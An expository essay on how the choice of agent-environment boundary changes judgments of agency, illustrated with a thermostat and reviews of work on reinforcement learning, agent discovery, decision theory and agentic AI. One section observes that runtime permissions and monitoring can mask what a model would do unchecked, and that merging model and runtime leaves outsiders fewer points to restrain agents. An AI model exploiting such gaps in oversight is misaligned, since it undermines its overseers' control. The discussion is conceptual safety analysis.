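People who agree about all the physics of a body or a town can still disagree about which boundaries an AI should respect. A thermostat makes it easier to see what depends on where we draw the boundary, because nobody's interests are at stake.

### Three boundaries for one thermostat

Suppose it is 5 degrees outside, as in the earlier comparison with a bare room. The room then needs 7.5 degrees' worth of heat per step to stay at 20. If the boiler adds 15 degrees when it burns for a whole step, the switch has to keep it on for half the time. We could draw the agent's boundary around the sensor and switch (the controller), around the controller and boiler (the heating system), or around the heating system and room (the heated room).

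| Agent | Observations | Actions | Goal | What it can act on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Air temperature at the sensor | Keeping the boiler on for half of each step | A room at 20 degrees | Boiler, room and outdoors |
| Heating system | Air temperature at the sensor | Giving off 7.5 degrees' worth of heat per step | A room at 20 degrees | Room and outdoors |
| Heated room | Cold coming through the walls | Leaking the same amount of heat through the walls | Staying at 20 degrees itself | Outdoors, which it barely warms |

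The heat from the boiler has a different role in each row. For the controller it is a consequence of an action, for the heating system it is the action, and for the heated room it is an internal process, like an animal burning food to keep warm. The heated room's goal concerns only itself, and its effect on the outdoors is a by-product of poor insulation. If we enclose the outdoors as well, nothing remains outside the boundary to observe or act on, and we are again describing a whole system, as Flint does.

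Suppose someone installs a weaker boiler that adds only 10 degrees per step. The room stays at 20 because the switch keeps the boiler on three-quarters of the time. If the agent is the controller, it has changed its behaviour to cope with a new environment, but if the agent is the heating system, it has a new part and behaves as before.

A participant in an online discussion credited Wentworth with the idea that one can think of the thermostat as optimizing the room or of the room as optimizing the thermostat. On the second reading, the room warms the sensor until the switch opens when the boiler supplies too much heat, and cools it until the switch closes when the boiler supplies too little. The room thereby steers the switch towards being on half the time.

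Changing the outside temperature helps to separate these readings. If it is −5 outside, the room still stays at 20, but the switch is on for five-sixths of the time instead of half. The room's heat supply also still equals its losses, but that is true of any room whose temperature has settled, even one with no heating. It is therefore no reason to call that balance this room's real goal.

Another participant wanted to keep the word "optimization" for computations that store a model of the world and a goal, and search for actions that further the goal. Neither the thermostat nor the room seems to do this. A simple bacterium, also raised in the discussion, is a harder case. It has sensors for heat, light and salt, and each sensor triggers a pattern of movement. One could say that the bacterium has a three-dimensional map and searches it, although each part is no more complicated than a thermostat.

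### Which policy is best

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) examines what depends on where the boundary is drawn in reinforcement learning. One example is a program that learns to play Atari games. The game produces a detailed image, software shrinks it, and a neural network uses the smaller image to choose a move. An engineer can treat the shrinking as part of the environment or as part of the agent. Abel and colleagues apply the same idea to the network itself. The agent could include all the network's layers, or only the last few, with the earlier layers treated as part of the environment.

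The boundary can also move the other way, towards the game's memory. Computer games get their random events from a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output looks random but is determined by a stored number. An agent that could observe the whole memory, including this number, would face a game with no chance in it. Jiang calls this extreme choice "boundary 0".

The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward among all policies that can use whatever crosses the boundary, so it can change when the boundary moves. Jiang constructs a case much like this game. The player can use early moves to weight a coin so that it lands heads 90% of the time instead of 50%, and must then guess how it landed. The optimal policy for a player who can't see the coin is to weight it and guess heads. A player who can see the coin wins every time by naming the side that is showing,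 and so has no reason to weight it.

A learner who can't see the coin would therefore gain nothing by imitating an expert who can. Jiang warns that this could happen in practice. Researchers have trained networks to imitate planning programs. These programs often copy the game's entire memory, including the random-number generator, which the network can't see.

The Bellman error also depends on the line. Many learning programs keep an estimate $f(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$. If the estimate is right for an agent that goes on to act optimally, it equals the expected reward $r$ now plus the estimate for the best action $a'$ in the next state $s'$, reduced by a factor $\gamma$ because later rewards count for less:

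$$f(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}f(s',a')\,\big]$$

The Bellman error measures the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation. Jiang's smallest example has a single step, so only the immediate reward matters. Situations A and B are equally likely, and the only available action earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The program estimates 0.5 in both. If A and B count as different states, the estimate is wrong by 0.5 every time. If the boundary comes after a processing step that merges them, there is one state, whose reward appears to be 0 or 1 at random with equal probability, and the estimate is exactly right. The program and its data are the same in both descriptions, yet a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 in the second and only −0.5 in the first, which is useless because no reward is below zero.

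Moving the boundary between agent and environment leaves some quantities unchanged, such as the average total reward that a fixed policy earns from the usual starting conditions, which anyone can estimate by running the policy many times. Many learning algorithms also behave the same wherever the boundary is, once an engineer has fixed the set of functions they can choose from. In these cases, moving the boundary changes the standard for judging the agent but not its behaviour. Suppose a thermostat's sensor rounds to the nearest degree. If the sensor is part of the environment, the thermostat may be doing as well as any agent could with those readings, but if the sensor is part of the agent, the same thermostat may fall short of an optimal policy that uses tenths of a degree.

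### Finding agents by experiment

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) try to identify the agents in a system by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. They point out that Flint's definition doesn't settle which parts of a system are agents. Looking for parts where a small change redirects the system doesn't settle it either, because changing almost any variable affects the outcome.

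The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule for how it depends on the other variables. The experimenter changes the mechanisms for the ice and the cheese and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about each change.

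| Chance of going the chosen way | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that adapts will choose right in the first and last rows and left in the other two, so its decision rule responds to both mechanisms. Two more tests show why. If the experimenter makes the reward independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means to something else. If its choice has no effect on anything, the mouse stops responding to the cheese too, so it had been adapting for the sake of the consequences. The algorithm then labels the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as its goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure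 recovers the correct diagram of decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to what it has learned.

A thermostat fails the test because it doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. But designers who knew about the cooler would have wired the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy no longer adapts. The boundary of the agent therefore extends into the past, unlike the three boundaries around the thermostat.

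The results also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are either correct or not. With all three variables in the model, the algorithm labels the blueprint as a decision and correct readings as its goal. If the experimenter leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the experimenter leaves out the readings instead, the blueprint is still the decision, but the goal is to produce a particular thermometer. Kenton and colleagues consider all three answers reasonable and conclude that what counts as a decision or a goal is "frame-dependent".

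In a common reinforcement learning design, one component (the critic) predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another (the actor) picks the action with the highest prediction. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, since the actor aims for a high prediction and the critic aims for an accurate one. A coarser model contains one agent that aims for reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models but reject a third, in which only the critic is an agent, because it wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

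The method can also merge agents we would want to keep separate. If a person and a robot assistant share the same goal, the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this as an error. It arises because the example breaks one of their assumptions, and they hope to correct it in later work. The algorithm would presumably also treat Ann and Ben, with their two-switch lamp, as a single agent.

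### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel and colleagues use Jiang and Kenton and colleagues to support the general thesis that any measurement of a system's agency depends on a reference frame. They require an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and behave adaptively. A reference frame is a set of four commitments, one for each of these properties. They claim that whether a system has each property depends on the corresponding commitment, but some of these four claims are stronger than others.

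Abel and colleagues claim that most agents have many plausible boundaries and that important quantities change with the choice. They mention Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which we can count as part of the person or not. Jiang's results support the claim for reinforcement learning, although some quantities stay the same. The support comes from a list of quantities, not from the theorem that Abel and colleagues cite, which is about whether data can confirm a learner's assumptions. One could object that the controller and the heating system are different objects, so it isn't surprising that their properties differ, just as an engine and a car have different weights. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and say that their argument doesn't depend on the boundary alone.

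They argue that whether something is the source of its own action depends on the variables in the causal model, so an agent can appear under one plausible choice of variables and not under another. A bird, for example, is the source of its wingbeats, whereas a wall hit by a wrecking ball isn't the source of its fall. But in the thermometer example, there is a decision somewhere under every choice of variables. One way to make the agent disappear is to leave out everything the decision affects, for instance by making the mouse's choice the only variable in the model. Such a model is a poor way to look for agents, so its failure to detect one is weak evidence that agency is relative. Kenton and colleagues provide better support for the claim when they say that the level of detail may affect whether their method discovers agents.

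We can describe any system, even a rock, as if it had a goal. A reward function that is zero everywhere also fits any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good. Experiments can rule out some goals, as changing the weather did for the thermostat, but not the zero reward. Observers therefore need a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to decide which goals are meaningful.

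People can agree on every fact about the thermostat and still disagree about whether it is adaptive. Its output changes with the temperature, so it is adaptive if any change in output counts. By the standard of Kenton and colleagues it isn't, because its rule never changes.

The four claims don't fully establish the thesis. Abel and colleagues state them for "nearly all" agents, for "many" systems, or for at least some cases. An agent also needs all four properties, so if a rock isn't adaptive by any sensible standard, it isn't an agent in any sensible frame, even if its other properties vary. The argument does show that anyone who measures agency should state their commitments, but not that changing those commitments would always change whether a system counts as an agent. Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and give neither a precise mathematical definition of a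 reference frame nor a formal proof. They suspect that the field already has the building blocks for both.

They also call the commitments "arbitrary". *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence would make agency a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. The paper instead sorts systems into three levels of information processing and requires the highest level for agency. But it begins with a system that receives external information through a sensory mechanism, so someone must already have separated the system from its surroundings.

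The objection also assumes that whatever is relative is subjective. A train passenger moves at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and at zero relative to the seat, and both figures are objective. Physicists know how to convert between the two and which quantities are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues have no such rules yet, although Jiang's unchanging quantities and the maps between Cartesian frames are possible starting points. The rejected diagram of the actor and critic shows that some descriptions lead to false conclusions about what a system is trying to influence. So the choice of description isn't entirely arbitrary, though several may pass every test.

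### Copies of one algorithm

All the boundaries around the thermostat enclosed connected objects. *Functional Decision Theory* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2017) suggests a boundary that may enclose things in different places.

Suppose two robots run identical code and can't communicate. Each can either give the other £10 or take £1 for itself. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the physical act that would cause the best outcome. Neither robot's act affects the other's, so each is better off taking the £1, and both end up with £1. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would cause the best outcome. Both robots run the same procedure, so they will both give or both take, and giving leaves each with £10.

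*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes an agent whose model of the world includes a variable for its own decision function. To evaluate an option, the agent sets this variable to that option and updates everything that depends on it. If only the agent's own action depends on the variable, the result is the same as in causal decision theory. If a copy's action or a forecast by someone who has studied the agent's reasoning also depends on the variable, the agent updates that too.

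Critch interprets such an agent as drawing its boundary around every part of the world that runs the same function and considering them all to be itself. Demski and Garrabrant had noted that physics doesn't settle whether one robot decides for both. Functional decision theory does settle it, at least for choices, but the robots' interests remain separate, since each wants money for itself and gives only because giving brings it £10. The boundary therefore includes both robots if it is drawn around what the agent decides, but only one if it is drawn around what the agent cares about. A forecast changes with the agent's decision in the same way as a copy's action does, yet few people would call a sheet of paper with a prediction on it part of the agent.

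Critch also argues that the theory only moves the problem of drawing boundaries from physical space to the space of algorithms, because the agent has to know when two nearly identical programs count as the same function. For example, two thermostats of the same model might be set to 20 and 21 degrees. Their circuits don't determine whether the setting is an input, so that both run the same function, or part of the program, so that they run different ones.

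### A language model and its runtime

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* divides the kind of AI agent companies now deploy into a language model and a runtime. The language model produces text, such as plans and requests to use tools, and the runtime is the software that acts on that text. The runtime assembles the model's prompt, stores memories, controls when to retry or stop, and enforces permissions. It also passes requests to tools, such as a search engine or a program that executes code, and adds the results to the model's next prompt.

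If the agent is the model alone, its observations and actions are all text, and even its memory is part of the environment. If we include the runtime, the memory is internal and the actions are calls to tools. If we include the tools as well, the actions are changes to files, databases or websites.

The choice of boundary affects claims about ability. The same model can work reliably or fail depending on the format of its prompts and on how the runtime stores memories and decides when to stop or retry. A poor runtime can therefore make a model seem much less capable than it is, until a small repair to the runtime reveals the model's ability. A test score measures the model and runtime together, so attributing it to the model alone assumes that another runtime would give similar results.

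Claims about safety also depend on where the boundary is drawn. If the runtime blocks every request to delete a file, the whole system doesn't delete files, but we still don't know what the model would do without the block. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* similarly treats alignment as a property of the model, and permissions or monitoring as safety engineering. Wentworth thinks instead that a language model isn't the kind of thing that is aligned or unaligned until someone specifies how it connects to the world. A commenter replied that tendencies from training might influence the model's behaviour across many set-ups, in which case it makes sense to ask how aligned the model is. Researchers could test for such tendencies by putting one model into many runtimes and seeing which behaviour stays the same.

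The test from *Discovering Agents* might also give different answers for the model and the whole system. If the "delete" command starts archiving files instead, a model with fixed weights can learn this from the tool's messages during a task, but it needs the runtime to save a note to remember the change in the next task. The whole system could then adapt from one task to the next when the model alone could not.

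The line between model and runtime is also shifting. Developers increasingly train models on whole sequences of tool use, so models can learn which tools to choose, when to stop and how to recover from errors, instead of relying on rules in the runtime. Companies may also sell the model and runtime as one product, which hides the division from users without removing it. The paper predicts that this trend will make agents work better on their own but give outsiders fewer places to check or restrain them.

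### Ways to choose

Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a reference frame, but suggest that the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance could provide a principle. On this view, we should treat something as an agent when doing so is useful, for instance because it helps us predict or explain its behavior.

How useful a boundary is depends on what we want to predict. A repairer installing a weaker boiler should treat the controller as the agent, because the controller will compensate by keeping the boiler on for longer. An engineer planning the gas supply cares about the heating system's output. Someone asking how much a house warms the street can treat the whole heated room as one thing. Usefulness still rules out bad choices, such as the diagram that misrepresents the actor and critic, but it may leave more than one good choice. Defenders of Markov blankets gave a similar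 answer when they appealed to a scientist's explanatory interests.

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, proposes a criterion that doesn't mention an observer's interests. Fagan treats the boundary as something to optimize and identifies the agent with the smallest boundary that maximizes two measures of physical efficiency. One of them, which Fagan calls intelligence, is

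$$\chi=\frac{\text{goal-directed work}}{\text{information irreversibly processed}}$$

The work includes effects far beyond the boundary, such as those of a large machine that the system sets off by flipping a single bit. It excludes events that would have happened anyway. The other measure, for which Fagan borrows the word "consciousness", divides the same work by the information the system preserves internally.

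For the thermostat, the first measure seems to favour the controller, which processes little information and is credited with the boiler's heat. If the boundary includes the boiler, and burning fuel counts as irreversible processing, the efficiency falls. This result is sensible, but the calculation requires a scale of description and a goal, because someone has to say which effects count as goal-directed work. We therefore can't use the criterion to determine whose goal the 20 degrees is unless we have already assumed that 20 degrees is the goal. The two measures also divide by different quantities, so one boundary might maximize the first and another the second.

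Wentworth treats the choice of boundary as an open question. He wants a way to draw it that roughly matches human instincts about when something seems to be robustly optimizing for an outcome. He suspects this is a special case of the more general question of how people pick out any subsystem from its environment. If so, a theory of how we come to see a chair or a cloud as one thing should also help with agents. But our instincts differ about the person with the stick and about the robots with identical code, so matching them may not produce a single boundary either.

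A commenter on Wentworth's view doubted that basic physics favours any boundary. The argument uses cellular automata, which are grid worlds like the Game of Life. Lewandowski and colleagues had relied on some of these worlds being computationally universal, meaning that they can run any program and so can contain any agent that a program can describe. The commenter instead relied on physical universality. An automaton is physically universal if, for any finite region and any transformation of its contents, some arrangement of the rest of the grid will carry out that transformation.

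The Game of Life is not physically universal. A large empty patch and the same patch with one live cell in the middle become identical after one step, so nothing outside can make them turn out differently. But Luke Schaeffer proved that physically universal automata exist. In such a world, controllers and the things they control are the same kind of system, and no wall can keep every possible influence out of a region. The commenter thinks our universe is plausibly like this, and concludes that the boundary between agent and environment is arbitrary and has no meaning at a low level.

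If the universe is physically universal, the laws of nature don't make any boundary impenetrable. A boundary can still be one that ordinary surroundings rarely get through, because the arrangement that would break through might almost never occur. A cell membrane only has to withstand the conditions that cells actually meet, and Critch's measure of infiltration likewise depends on what tends to happen.

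The commenter also asked for a theory of agency that gives consistent answers wherever we put the boundary. The model was quantum mechanics, where physicists can choose where to divide the measuring apparatus from the thing measured, provided that the descriptions agree. Jiang achieves something like this for one learning algorithm. This version of the theory states its assumptions as averages over the data that the system generates, so moving the boundary doesn't change whether they are true. The drawback is a more modest standard, which compares the program only with a policy that its own set of functions can express and leaves out better policies that another boundary would allow. In the example with situations A and B, this version guarantees an average reward of 0.5 in both descriptions.
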